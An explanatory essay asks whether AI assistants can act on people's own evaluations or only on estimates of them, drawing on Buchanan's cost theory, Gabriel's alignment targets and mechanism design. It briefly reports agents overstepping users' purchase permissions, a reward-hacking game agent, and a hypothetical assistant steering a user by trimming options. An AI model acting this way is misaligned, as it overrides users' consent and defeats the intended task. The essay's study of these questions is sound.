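# Can AI systems act on people's own evaluations of their interests, or only on estimates of them?

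## What it means to use a person's own evaluation

People constantly make decisions that affect others. Officials route roads past other people's houses, adult children pick nursing homes for their parents, and AI assistants now book flights and buy shoes. A *chooser* is any person or machine in that position. Most people would say that a chooser should care how the affected person evaluates the outcome. Economists and philosophers dispute whether a chooser can act on that evaluation at all, or only on the chooser's own estimate of it. The dispute now matters in practice because developers train AI systems on what people say, click and rate, then describe the systems as *aligned* with human preferences, meaning that they do what people want or value.

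### Three ways to book a flight

Ana has to fly to Lisbon on Friday. Her AI assistant has found two seats, one on a cheap flight at 5 a.m. and one on a dearer flight at noon. It can do one of three things:

- (a) ask Ana which flight she wants, and book the one she names;
- (b) ask Ana, weigh her answer with whatever else it knows about her, and book the flight that comes out ahead;
- (c) leave Ana alone, predict what she would say, and book that.

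Ana's *own evaluation* is her judgement of how good or bad each flight would be for her. The assistant can't observe this directly and can at most get a *report*, which is anything Ana says or signals about her evaluation, such as an answer, a rating, a vote or a bid. A report can differ from the evaluation. For example, Ana might say "5 a.m." because she is in a hurry or feels sheepish about the fare. An *imputed estimate* is any value the assistant assigns to a flight on Ana's behalf, however it arrived at that value.

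In (a), Ana's answer is a *report that decides*. Once she has said "noon", the rule determines the booking, whatever the assistant believes about her. In (b), the same answer is a *report as evidence*. The assistant uses it to update its estimate, then picks the flight based on that estimate. We can tell the two apart by asking whether the booking could change if Ana gave the same answer but the assistant believed something different about her. If it could, her report was evidence.

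Suppose Ana took the early flight on eight of her last ten trips, so the assistant starts with an 80% probability that she prefers 5 a.m. and a 20% probability that she prefers noon. In (b), it asks her, and she says noon. Its designers assumed that people name the flight they really prefer 70% of the time. (An assumed formula of this kind, linking what people value to what they say or choose, is a *choice model*.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that she prefers noon is now 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 37%, so the assistant books the 5 a.m. flight even though she said noon. If the designers had assumed 90% instead, the probability would be about 69% and the assistant would book the noon flight, but its decision would still depend on a number in its choice model. In (c), the assistant skips the update and acts on the original 80%. Both (b) and (c) end in an imputed estimate,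 even though (b) consults her.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) tested something close to this in a flight-booking game. One player received hidden weights on eight features of a flight, such as carrier and price, and described the flight they wanted in their own words. The other player booked it. In later rounds, with new flights on offer, the booking player could ask again or guess, and earned more for a correct guess made without asking. A request like "I'd like the JetBlue flight" can decide today's booking and also serve as evidence of a liking for JetBlue that will matter for the next one. A model that used both kinds of information was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that took the words only as pointing to a flight. The researchers could check the models' accuracy because they had assigned the hidden weights themselves,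 but nobody has an answer key like that for Ana.

*Preference elicitation* is the general term for asking people questions or offering them options to find out what they want. In a travel task from *UserBench* (2025), a test environment for AI agents, Claude 4 Sonnet asked about airlines and checked bags, and learned that the user didn't mind a connection if it meant seeing a different airport. Such a conversation can feel a lot like (a) to the person answering, but it is closer to (b) if the agent then works out a recommendation from the answers.

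### Accuracy and authority

Even if the assistant in (c) correctly predicts what Ana would say on every one of a thousand trips, the estimates are still the assistant's, and its judgement settles every booking. Under (a), Ana's judgement settles the booking, even when she misreads the departure time and ends up on a flight she hates. Better prediction makes the assistant's estimates more accurate, meaning closer to Ana's evaluation, but it doesn't change whose judgement determines the outcome, which is a question of authority.

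Medical ethics has a clearer version of the same case. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Bob, a competent patient who needs a feeding tube after a stroke and refuses the operation. His doctor treats the refusal as one component of what is good for him, finds that it outweighs the rest, and tells Bob she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he wants because he wants it, but he can still object that the decision was never hers to make. In Groll's terms, she treated his will as *substantially* decisive, because it outweighed the other considerations. She should have treated it as *structurally* decisive, so that it settled the matter without being weighed against them.

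Groll explains the difference by comparing demands with claims of fact. Evidence against an expert's claim weakens the reason to believe it, and nobody can sensibly say "I know this is false, but your saying so gives me a reason to believe it." But the doctor can be convinced that leaving Bob alone will do him no good and still have sufficient reason to do it, because Bob is the one entitled to demand it. Option (a) treats Ana's "noon" as a demand, while (b) treats it as a claim about her. Option (b) doesn't match Bob's case exactly, since Bob's doctor counts Bob's getting his way as part of Bob's good, while the assistant uses Ana's answer to find out what she wants, but both put the person's answer into their own calculation.

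Estimating a person's interests is still sometimes appropriate. Groll's other patient, Carl, needs the same tube but is confused and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. Someone has to judge what is good for Carl, and may properly let his protests be the deciding factor. Groll also quotes a respectable opposing view from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that helping people to fulfil their desires already respects their autonomy. On this view, Ana has no grounds for complaint if an assistant never mispredicts her.

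In 2026 Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, reported an experiment that tried to isolate whether people care who decides, apart from what they get. They had 1,422 people make ten choices between lotteries, then used each person's answers to construct two lotteries that the person valued about equally. Next they measured how much each person would pay to pick between those two instead of having someone else pick. There was almost nothing to gain from choosing, but 53.8% would still pay to do it, while 27.1% would pay to hand the choice over and 19.1% would pay nothing either way. The average willingness to pay to choose fell by half when a coin toss replaced the human delegate. Lotteries are a poor proxy for decisions about flights or feeding tubes, and Freundt and colleagues allow that the preference may depend heavily on context. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study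 of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found a preference for choosing to be widespread in nine countries, but with stark differences between them. Still, the result is evidence against both the idea that only accuracy counts and the idea that everybody wants to be asked.

Surveys about AI agents suggest the same, though stated answers are limited evidence. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 US adults distinguished how much of a task an agent should carry out from who should hold final authority. In their written answers, they tended to let the agent do a great deal as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

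Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, separate preference from permission in online shopping. A shoe can suit a shopper's taste exactly even though the product page omits the one thing she worries about, or the sale is final. Fifteen annotators, playing shoppers from written profiles, marked how far an agent could go without confirmation: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. Most of their judgements were "confirm first". Across sixteen language models, the agents overstepped these limits, and bought even where their own output had flagged the product evidence as missing. Shimizu and colleagues then trained a small model on each annotator's own labels. With 30 to 40 labels, it predicted that person's remaining ones with a median score of 0.79 (from 0.61 to 0.93, depending on the person), which beat every general-purpose setting they tried. But a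 predicted permission is also an imputed estimate, so an assistant that uses one to decide whether to ask Ana is still guessing, this time about whether it needs to ask.

Asking a person doesn't guarantee that the answer is her own evaluation, either. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of humanlike AI, treats the *authorship* of a decision as a separate concern from the accuracy of the beliefs behind it, and notes that someone who has gradually outsourced her judgement to a system may be entirely satisfied with this. If Ana says "noon" because the assistant nudged her towards it, her report still determines what happens, but the decision may not have been hers.

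### What there is to evaluate

So far we have treated "what Ana wants" as one thing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might align with, and a few more facts about Ana are enough to make them conflict.

| Target | What the assistant goes by | Ana's case | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her literal words | "Get me the cheapest seat on Friday" | 5 a.m. |
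| Expressed intentions | What she meant | The cheapest seat at a civilised hour | Noon |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows | Eight early flights in ten trips | 5 a.m. |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | She doesn't know that the airline often cancels the early flight | Noon |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | She is getting over pneumonia and needs the sleep | Noon |
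| Values | What morally ought to happen, as she or her society defines it | A charity is paying, and she thinks donors' money shouldn't buy comfort | 5 a.m. |

Informed preferences and interests agree here only by luck. If Ana learns about the cancellations and is reminded about her lungs, she may still want the dawn flight because she likes landing with the day ahead of her. Her informed preference would then switch to the 5 a.m. flight, even though the noon flight would still be in her interests. Gabriel draws on Hume to make the general point that full information and sound means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including goals that harm the person who has them.

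Each target has problems. Following instructions literally leads to the King Midas problem. Gabriel's modern example is an agent that was trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners and went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. Following intentions is better, but Ana can intend something foolish. Behaviour is ambiguous, since eight early flights could reflect a taste for low fares, a taste for early arrivals, or an employer who did the booking. It also doesn't show what she would want in situations she hasn't met, such as flying while convalescent. Preferences adapt to circumstances, so if Ana could never afford a noon seat, she may have stopped wanting one. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds the long-documented gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024)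 reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, but notes that existing efforts still rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want.

Using informed preferences fixes some of this by supposing a *latent preference*, something Ana wants underneath her mistakes, haste or lack of information. Someone then has to decide what counts as a mistake. Gabriel calls this a corrective lens, and the assistant makes that judgment unless it simply tells Ana about the cancellations and asks again. Grill, in *Respect for what?*, considers a person who chooses one thing, prefers another, and would prefer a third without her false beliefs. He would respect both choices and preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. That is sensible enough, but the assistant still has to work out which preferences qualify.

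Ana's word settles less when the target is her interests or values. If "best for her" means objectively best, she can be wrong about it, so her answer is only evidence. Interests also give no guidance when people's claims conflict. If Ana's colleague Ben is on the same booking and has the opposite taste in departure times, someone has to judge whether one of them gains more than the other loses, which is an *interpersonal comparison*. Gabriel favours values partly because moral principles can handle such conflicts and can combine several of the other targets. He concedes that in practice a system would align with beliefs about value, since it has no access to value itself. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition of values is too vague to put into operation, and proposes limiting it to the criteria people choose by for their own sake rather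 than as a means to something else.

Gabriel's list covers what to aim at, but not who decides whether the system has achieved it. Ana can settle what her instruction was, and usually what she meant by it, but her revealed preferences can only be inferred from her behavior. Most current training aims at something close to revealed preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the standard methods assume a reward or utility function can represent human preferences well. One of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a system to score highly on a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would judge an output.

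### Three possible answers

One answer is that the assistant can never act on Ana's own evaluation. The economist James Buchanan argued that a chooser can only use his own estimate. On that view, (a) is just (b) with complete trust in Ana's word, because the assistant, or whoever designed it, has concluded that her word is the best guide available. The assistant also chose which two flights to show her and had to work out what she meant by "the noon one". A second answer is that some procedures avoid this problem. Where a rule ties the outcome to a vote, a bid or a plain yes or no, nobody's opinion of the person affects the result. A third answer is that every procedure involves a little estimation, and what matters is how sure the assistant would have to be that Ana was wrong before it overrode her. With the 90% choice model above, it would override her if its prior on the early flight were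 more than 90%, whereas under (a) it would not override her at any prior.

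## The argument that a chooser can only use his own estimate

In *Cost and Choice*, James Buchanan (1969) complained that economists defined "cost" correctly in the early chapters of their textbooks, then ignored the definition when they applied it to policy. Few economists took up the book, but its argument bears directly on Ana's assistant. If Buchanan is right, the assistant will still book the flight based on its own estimates, however many questions it asks Ana.

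### From cost to other people's losses

Buchanan begins with a person choosing for himself. He tells the reader that the cost of reading his preface is the value the reader puts on the best alternative, such as a nap. An observer with a watch can count the minutes spent reading, and can price them if he knows what the reader earns. But he doesn't know how good the nap seemed to the reader, which is what could have stopped the reader from going on.

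The argument then runs in four steps:

1. The cost that influences a choice is the value the chooser puts on what he gives up by making it.
2. This value is a forecast. Once he has chosen, the rejected option never happens, so neither he nor anybody else finds out what it would have been worth.
3. The value exists only in the chooser's mind, and nobody else can observe it directly.
4. So when a choice takes something away from other people, their loss influences the choice only through the value that the chooser puts on it.

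Buchanan also says that only the chooser can bear the cost of a choice. By cost he means *choice-influencing* cost, the chooser's own valuation beforehand. The loss that follows is *choice-influenced* cost, which can fall on anyone, as it does when officials spend other people's taxes. A shopper who buys on credit weighs the bill in the shop and suffers the loss when it arrives. If the bill goes to her husband, he suffers the loss, but only her own idea of how much he would mind could have stopped her from buying. Adam Martin, who defended Buchanan on Econlib in 2023, points out that a subjectivist about cost can accept that hailstorms and taxes both impose losses on people.

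*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) contains a formal counterpart to step 3, a proof about Robinson Crusoe choosing one of three ends. His choice shows that he ranks the end he picked above the other two, but not how he ranks those two against each other. Two Crusoes could have the same options and do the same things, yet give up something different, because each gives up whichever rejected end he ranks second. Suppose Ana could also have taken a 6 p.m. flight, and she booked the noon one. Her assistant couldn't tell from that booking whether the early flight or the 6 p.m. one was her next choice.

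But the proof shows only that one choice leaves the ranking open, which is weaker than step 3. A second choice, on a day when the noon flight was full, would fill in the rest of the ranking, although it still wouldn't show how strongly she preferred one option to the other.

### The dictator and the foxhound

Step 4 is easiest to see when the chooser bears none of the loss. Buchanan imagines a dictator deciding whether to levy a tax for a public project. The dictator won't pay any of the tax, so only the value he places on what his subjects would have enjoyed with the money can hold him back. Their own valuations can affect the decision only by affecting his. If he thinks their pleasures are worthless, he gives up nothing he values by levying the tax, however badly they want to keep the money.

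A voter in a democracy is partly in the dictator's position. His own share of the tax affects his decision directly, but everyone else's share affects it only through the value he places on it. Adding up all the tax bills would therefore measure the cost that influences the decision only if every participant valued a dollar paid by someone else as much as one he paid himself. Buchanan thought this assumption was plainly absurd. Ana's assistant is closer to the dictator than to the voter, since it won't be on either flight.

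In the foxhound example, a man keeps a pack of hounds within earshot of his neighbour and is thinking of buying one more. The hound costs $100, and he expects $160 worth of enjoyment from it. The extra noise will cost the neighbour $45. The owner is considerate, so he estimates his neighbour's loss, and his estimate is also $45. He therefore counts the total cost as $145, which is less than $160, and buys the hound.

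The two figures of $45 match because Buchanan chose them to. Suppose the neighbour is a light sleeper and his true loss is $70.

| Owner's figure for the loss | Neighbour's true loss | Decision | Net gain to the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $45 | Buys | $15 |
| $45 | $70 | Buys | −$10 |
| $70 | $70 | Doesn't buy | $0 |
| $70 | $45 | Doesn't buy | $0, missing a gain of $15 |

The owner buys the hound whenever his estimate of the neighbour's loss is below $60, which is his $160 of enjoyment minus the price. The neighbour's true loss could be $5 or $500, and the owner would make the same decision unless something made him revise his estimate. A complaint from the neighbour could do that, but only as evidence. A sympathetic owner might raise his estimate from $45 to $70 and not buy the hound. If he thought the neighbour complained habitually, he might raise it only to $50 and still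 buy.

The owner's figure also combines how much he thinks the neighbour minds with how much he cares. Buchanan considers a second owner who counts the loss at only $16. He may believe that the noise will hardly bother his neighbour, or he may know that it will cost the neighbour $45 but give that loss about a third of the weight he would give his own. Telling him the true figure would help only in the first case.

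Buchanan himself was arguing against the corrective tax that economists in the tradition of A. C. Pigou recommend for nuisances, set equal to the harm the nuisance does to others. Suppose an official taxes the new hound at $45. The considerate owner now adds up the price, the tax and his own concern for the neighbour, which total $190, so he gives up a hound that would have left the two of them better off by $15. Even the owner who counts the loss at $16 gives up the hound, because his total is $161. The tax rests on the official's estimate of what the owner was thinking, which assumes that he ignores his neighbour altogether. Buchanan concedes that this assumption is more reasonable for someone who drops litter in a big city, where the people affected are strangers.

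It also isn't clear how the official would arrive at his $45. In another of Buchanan's cases, factory smoke dirties a housewife's washing. She can't buy a little more clean air the way she can buy a little more soap, so her behaviour doesn't show what clean air is worth to her. Buchanan thinks any estimate will be almost wholly arbitrary until she faces a choice about it. This is hard to reconcile with the foxhound example, where he lets an expert observer put a reasonable figure on the neighbour's loss.

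### Knowing what people want and choosing by it

Buchanan's last chapter, on decisions outside markets, separates two problems: knowing what other people value and choosing according to those values. Economists had spent decades on the first problem while disputing whether socialist planning could work.

*The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) traces the dispute to a 1920 article by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. Mises argued that if nobody privately owns factories and machines, there is no market in them, and so no prices that reflect how scarce they are. Without such prices, planners can't tell which of the many things they could produce are worth producing. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied that a planning board would only need to watch its warehouses, cutting prices when stocks piled up and raising them when stocks ran low.

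Friedrich Hayek, who took Mises's side, stressed that much of the relevant knowledge is of a kind a board can't collect. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, sets out Hayek's contrast between data, such as incomes and credit scores, and the situated, often inarticulate knowledge people have of their own abilities and preferences. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* draws a parallel with AI by treating Soviet planning as an attempt at value alignment. Planners could prioritise whatever they believed mattered most for people's wellbeing, but they still had to find out what people needed, and a driver whose windscreen wipers were stolen had trouble replacing them.

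Buchanan sympathised with Mises and Hayek, but in *L.S.E. cost theory in retrospect*, written in 1972, he said that everyone in the debate had been wrong to focus on whether planners could calculate. He gives the reason in *Cost and Choice*, where he imagines a socialist state that discovers an oracle. The oracle reveals everybody's preferences and every production technique, so the planners can calculate perfectly. Even then, he says, the results will be efficient only if the person deciding acts as a "rule-following automaton", and the state would have to turn its planners into "economic eunuchs". An ordinary planner who knows exactly what everyone wants still has a career and tastes of his own, and these will affect how he uses that knowledge.

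The 1972 essay illustrates this with two physically identical firms, one run by its owner and the other by a public official. Expanding output would have the same measurable consequences at both firms, but only the owner stands to gain or lose the profit, so the two men weigh different costs. Lange's board faces the same problem. It needs little information, but someone still has to raise the price of bread when stocks run low, even if his own relatives are in the queue.

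Buchanan noticed that economists were making opposite assumptions about human nature in the two literatures, and he called both the hound's owner and the planner caricatures. The corrective tax works as intended only if the owner is entirely selfish, while planning works only if the planner gives his own interests no weight.

### An official with the right priorities

Buchanan uses a small table of payoffs to show why the natural remedy, rewarding the official for doing what is good for the public, is harder than it sounds. The official has to choose between actions *a* and *b* without knowing whether event *x* or event *y* will happen. Each combination of action and event has a value to the community and a value to him personally. The averages in the last column assume that *x* and *y* are equally likely.

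| | If *x* happens | If *y* happens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action *a*, community | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Action *b*, community | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Action *a*, official | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Action *b*, official | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

The official ranks the four outcomes as the community does. Both rank *a* with *x* first, then *b* with *y*, then *b* with *x*, and *a* with *y* last. But on average, the community does better with *a* and the official does better with *b*.

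The official and the community rank the outcomes in the same order, but they differ on how much better one outcome is than another. Choosing *a* over *b* gains the community 50 if *x* happens and loses it 40 if *y* happens, so *a* is the better bet for the community whenever the probability of *x* is above 40/90, or about 44%. The official gains 2 if *x* happens and loses 3 if *y* happens, so he prefers *a* only when the probability is above 60%. If the probability is between 44% and 60%, he will choose against the community's interest.

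Paying the official a fixed share of the community's payoff would make the two thresholds equal. With a 5% share, for example, his payoffs would be 5 and 1 for *a* and 2.5 and 3 for *b*, and he would choose *a* at equal odds. Buchanan doubts that this fully solves the problem. The official's attitude to risk may be different when he has only a small share at stake. The incentive is also weak. The community's advantage of 5 from choosing *a* is worth only 0.25 to him, so he may not bother to work out which action is better.

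An auditor also cannot easily detect when he breaks the rule. Two honest officials who disagree about the odds will choose differently, and since only one of *x* and *y* will happen, nobody can tell afterwards which official followed the rule.

The arithmetic applies to well-meaning choosers too. Suppose Ana would rather fly at 5 a.m. than at noon but would hate to be stranded, and the airline often cancels the early flight. An assistant that had only the order of her preferences couldn't decide which flight to book. It would also need information about how much she dislikes being stranded compared with flying at noon.

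### Whether a machine is the automaton

Someone might object that Buchanan was writing about human choosers, whose own interests get in the way, while a booking assistant has no personal interests to serve. In *AI and Economic Calculation*, on the blog Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling quotes Stephen Phelan's remark that a machine "does not care" about the significance of one economic judgement over another, and that people have to tell it what matters. She takes this as a reason machines can't replace human judgement in an economy. But Buchanan was asking for a planner who doesn't follow his own preferences, and a machine with no preferences seems to meet that requirement better than any official.

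The objection is partly right, because much of the problem of choosing comes from the chooser's personal stakes, and a machine may have none. But the people who tell the machine what matters do have stakes. The Independent Institute's *Can Artificial Intelligence Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?* argues that the programmers of a planning machine would have to make normative decisions, and that in the United States members of Congress would press the programmers to include their demands. The Institute is a free-market think tank and not neutral about planning, but the point doesn't depend on its politics. A travel company that earns more commission on expensive seats has its own payoffs, and could give Ana's assistant a scoring rule with the same defect as the official's payoffs. The assistant could then follow the rule perfectly and still book the wrong flight.

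A machine can follow a bad rule without having bad motives. The boat in Gabriel's CoastRunners example went in circles even though it had no interests of its own to protect. Developers train today's assistants instead of writing out their rules line by line, so a system may end up following a rule that nobody intended. To meet Buchanan's condition, a machine must have the right rule as well as no interests of its own.

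An assistant wholly devoted to Ana's interests would solve the problem of choosing, but the problem of knowing would remain. Buchanan mentions computers only once in this discussion, to say that in a world of complete certainty a computer could make all the choices, if there were any real choices left to make. Ana's assistant doesn't work under certainty. Its booking could still depend on whether its choice model produced 70% or 90%, so it would still be acting on an imputed estimate.

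Combining the oracle and the automaton would in principle let a chooser act on somebody else's evaluation, though Buchanan doesn't dwell on this. If an oracle announced Ana's evaluation, and the assistant booked whatever the oracle announced regardless of its other information, her own evaluation would determine the booking. Nobody has an oracle, but an assistant could apply the same kind of rule to what Ana says.

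### How good an estimate can be

The argument doesn't show that the chooser's estimate has to be wrong. Buchanan says that nobody else can measure a person's evaluation because nobody else can observe it directly, but this doesn't follow. Physicists have good estimates of the temperature at the centre of the Sun, which nobody observes directly. Buchanan also accepts that economists predict behaviour quite successfully by treating people as though they responded to money costs. Martin says Buchanan wanted economists to keep that predictive theory alongside the subjective one.

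*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) makes the corresponding case against Mises and Hayek. It argues that where consumption patterns change slowly, planners can forecast demand by combining standard machine-learning models with people's own predictions. The paper holds that the claim that value is purely subjective fits basic goods such as food, shelter and electricity poorly, but it accepts that a market might do somewhat better if tastes varied widely and changed constantly. This distinction seems fair. Forecasting how much bread a town will eat is easier than forecasting how much one man will mind a barking dog, and the difficulty of forecasting Ana's taste in departure times is probably somewhere in between.

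An estimate doesn't have to be exact, either. The hound's owner makes the right decision as long as his figure is on the same side of $60 as the neighbour's true loss. If the true loss is $45, he could overestimate it by $14 and still make the right decision.

The best reply on Buchanan's behalf is that it can be hard to find out when an estimate of what something is worth to another person is wrong. A weather forecaster can check his forecast the next day. A planner who forecasts the demand for bread can check the sales figures, but these show only what people bought at a certain price from a certain range of goods, not how much the bread meant to anyone. The hound's owner may never get any feedback, because his neighbour never faces a choice that would reveal what peace and quiet is worth to him. If the neighbour has a baby and his loss rises from $45 to $70, the owner's estimate will stay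 at $45 until the owner hears about it.

The argument allows that estimates can be reliable, especially where tastes are stable and the estimator gets regular corrections. But the corrections come from what people say and do, so a good track record shows that the estimates match people's reports and behaviour. Whether they also match people's evaluations depends on how well those reports and behaviour reflect the evaluations.

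### Whether the argument is trivial

A more awkward objection is that Buchanan has only noticed that every belief belongs to the person who holds it. When a nurse takes a patient's temperature, the belief that he has a fever is hers, but it doesn't follow that she can act only on her own estimate and never on his temperature. The same seems true of the hound's owner, who can act on his neighbour's loss even though he has to estimate it.

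Part of the answer is that the nurse has a thermometer. If the patient's temperature had been normal, the reading would have been different and so would the treatment. The owner has no comparable way to measure the loss, so he did the same thing in the example when the true loss went from $45 to $70. The distinction matters for anyone who presents estimates of other people's losses as measurements. Buchanan says that an expert in cost-benefit analysis "cannot have it both ways". If she counts only what she can objectively measure, such as money spent, her totals leave out much of what people care about. Any figures she adds for the rest are her own valuations, and she can't claim scientific precision for them.

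Byron Carson, reviewing the book for Econlib in 2024, thinks Buchanan would end all cost-benefit analyses except those that people carry out for their own choices. That conclusion seems stronger than the premises support. An official deciding about a road is better off with a careful estimate of how residents will be affected than with a careless one, as long as she remembers that the estimate is her own.

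The objection succeeds against the most sweeping version of Buchanan's conclusion. Almost by definition, any chooser weighs his own valuations. But other people's evaluations can sometimes settle what happens, because not every decision has to come from one person's weighing. Suppose a by-law allows the owner to add a hound only if his neighbour signs a consent form, and the neighbour wants $70 to sign. The hound is worth only $60 more to the owner than its price, so paying the neighbour isn't worth it to him. He has to do without the hound, even if he is certain that the noise would do his neighbour no more than $45 of harm.

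## Procedures in which people's own reports decide

The by-law about the hound also allows the two men to make a deal. If the neighbour's own price for signing is $45 instead of $70, any payment between $45 and $60 leaves both better off, and they can agree on one without anyone estimating how much the noise bothers the neighbour.

A follower of Buchanan could reply that whoever wrote the by-law was a chooser too. But the writer only had to decide that neighbours should be able to refuse, not guess what this neighbour thinks of barking. The same answer applies to the claim that an assistant that books whatever Ana says is just trusting her completely. An assistant bound by a rule has to keep booking what she says, even after learning something that could lead a trusting assistant to stop.

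A fixed rule for turning reports into outcomes isn't enough to make the reports decide, since a program that combines Ana's answer with its prior by Bayes' rule also follows one. The procedures differ in what a person can achieve by answering. With the 70% choice model, no answer would have got Ana the noon flight. Under the by-law, the neighbour can keep the hound out whatever anyone believes about him. In a vote or an auction, other people's reports can defeat a person's report, but a belief about her can't.

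### What the report settles and what it doesn't

Every such procedure leaves some things for the person to settle and fixes others before she says a word.

| Procedure | What her report settles | What somebody has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Consent or veto | Whether one proposal goes ahead | The proposal, whose consent counts, and what happens after a "no" |
| Menu | Which listed option happens | The list, and what happens if she picks nothing |
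| Exchange | Whether she trades at the price on offer | Who owns what, and how much money each person starts with |
| Vote | Her share of the count | The options, the voters and the counting rule |
| Auction | How high she is willing to go | What is for sale, who may bid, and that money is the measure |

The last column can matter more than the middle one. Suppose Ana likes the 6 p.m. flight best, then noon, then 5 a.m., and the travel company earns its biggest commission on the noon flight. If the assistant has estimated her ranking correctly, it only has to leave the 6 p.m. flight off the list for Ana to pick noon. Her answer will determine the booking, but the company will have used an estimate of her ranking to get the result it wanted.

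Initial rights matter in a similar way. If the by-law had let owners keep as many hounds as they liked, a neighbour who stood to lose $70 would have had to pay between $60 and $70 to keep the new hound away. If he couldn't spare $60, he wouldn't get his quiet at all. In the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the cash. Krier adds that people demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, which economists call the endowment effect. So even the neighbour's own price may depend on whether the by-law gives him the right to begin with.

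### Reports that people have a reason to distort

The neighbour may also lie about his price. He doesn't know that the hound is worth $60 to the owner on top of what it costs. Suppose he thinks every figure from $40 to $80 is equally likely. Asking for his true price of $45 would gain him nothing, since the payment would only just make up for the noise. If he makes a single offer to sign for *p* dollars, he gains *p* − 45 when the owner accepts, and the chance of that is (80 − *p*)/40. His expected gain is the product of the two, which is highest when he asks for $62.50. The owner refuses that offer, and they lose a deal that would have left them $15 better off between them. The procedure again involves an estimate, this time the neighbour's estimate of what the hound is worth to the owner.

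The by-law could remove the temptation by fixing the payment at $50 and letting each man say only yes or no. Neither could then change the price by lying. But a neighbour whose true price was $55 would say no, even though the hound is worth $60 to the owner. Somebody would also have to choose the $50, presumably by estimating how much neighbours tend to mind.

A *second-price auction* uses the bids to set the price instead. Three passengers want the last seat on the noon flight. It is worth $60 to Ana, $45 to Mia and $30 to Tom. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the seat but pays only the second-highest bid. If they all bid honestly, Ana wins and pays $45.

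None of the bidders can do better by lying. Ana pays $45 with any bid above $45, and with a lower bid she loses a seat worth $15 more to her than she would have paid. Mia could win by bidding $65, but she would pay $60 for something she values at $45. In general, the price a bidder faces is the highest rival bid, which she can't change. An honest bid wins when the seat is worth more to her than that price and loses when it is worth less. She therefore doesn't have to guess what the others will bid, and the auctioneer can rely on her bid without guessing anything about her.

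This auction comes about as close as any procedure does to acting on people's own evaluations, if the bidders know what the seat is worth to them and don't collude. But it measures those evaluations in money. If Tom is ill and nearly broke, his $30 may reflect a greater need than Ana's $60, and the auction can't take that into account.

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the winner pays her own bid, so people bid less than the seat is worth to them. If each of the three values is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the bidders care only about their average gain, then in equilibrium everyone bids two-thirds of their value. Ana, Mia and Tom would bid $40, $30 and $20. Now suppose the auctioneer asks for their true values and promises to enter two-thirds of each as a bid. Nobody has a reason to lie to him, because he already lowers their bids for them. The same person wins and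 pays the same amount.

The *revelation principle* generalises this trick. If people reach a result in equilibrium under any procedure, a designer can reach the same result by asking them directly for their private information, under a rule that makes honesty an equilibrium. But the designer may need to know a lot to write that rule. The two-thirds in the example depends on the number of bidders and on assumptions about what seats are worth to people. The rule therefore relies on estimates of people in general, which the second-price auction doesn't need, though once it is in place, no belief about Ana in particular affects what she gets.

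Two theorems show that a good result is often unavailable, which is compatible with the principle. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick one outcome from people's rankings, without payments or lotteries. If at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order, then either one person always gets her favourite of these outcomes or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose seven colleagues have to travel together and vote for a flight, with ties going to the earlier departure. Three vote for 5 a.m., three for noon, and one for 6 p.m., so the 5 a.m. flight wins. If the last voter likes noon second best, she would have gained by voting for noon, which would then have won, but her vote would have misrepresented her evaluation.

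The theorem's exception, in which one person always gets her favourite outcome, is called dictatorship. Most people would want this when Ana picks a flight for herself. Majority rule between two outcomes also avoids the problem, since nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less.

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem covers bargains like the one over the hound, where the buyer and seller each know only what the thing is worth to themselves, and either figure could be the higher. In such bargains, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the thing more if it must also make honesty an equilibrium, let both sides refuse to take part, and use no outside money. A better-drafted by-law might therefore lose fewer good deals than the one that cost the two men $15, but it would still lose some.

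### Agreement as a test

In *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy*, published ten years before *Cost and Choice*, Buchanan (1959) asked what economists could usefully say about policy if they couldn't measure people's satisfaction or compare it between people. He assumed an economist who doesn't know people's preferences, and complained that welfare economists tended to assume an all-knowing observer. His economist can still call a proposal efficient, but this is only her estimate of how other people value it. The proposal is therefore a hypothesis, which she tests by seeing whether everyone agrees to it. Buchanan compared her to a doctor who tries one treatment after another, except that a doctor can see whether the patient recovers, while the economist has only people's agreement to go on.

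Buchanan required full compensation for anyone who would lose from the change, and he defined that as whatever payments secure everyone's consent, not an expert's assessment of the damage. Boettke and King (2021), in *James M. Buchanan on “the relatively absolute absolutes” and “truth judgments” in politics*, describe the result as a system in which economists are the equals of their fellow citizens and every citizen has an effective veto.

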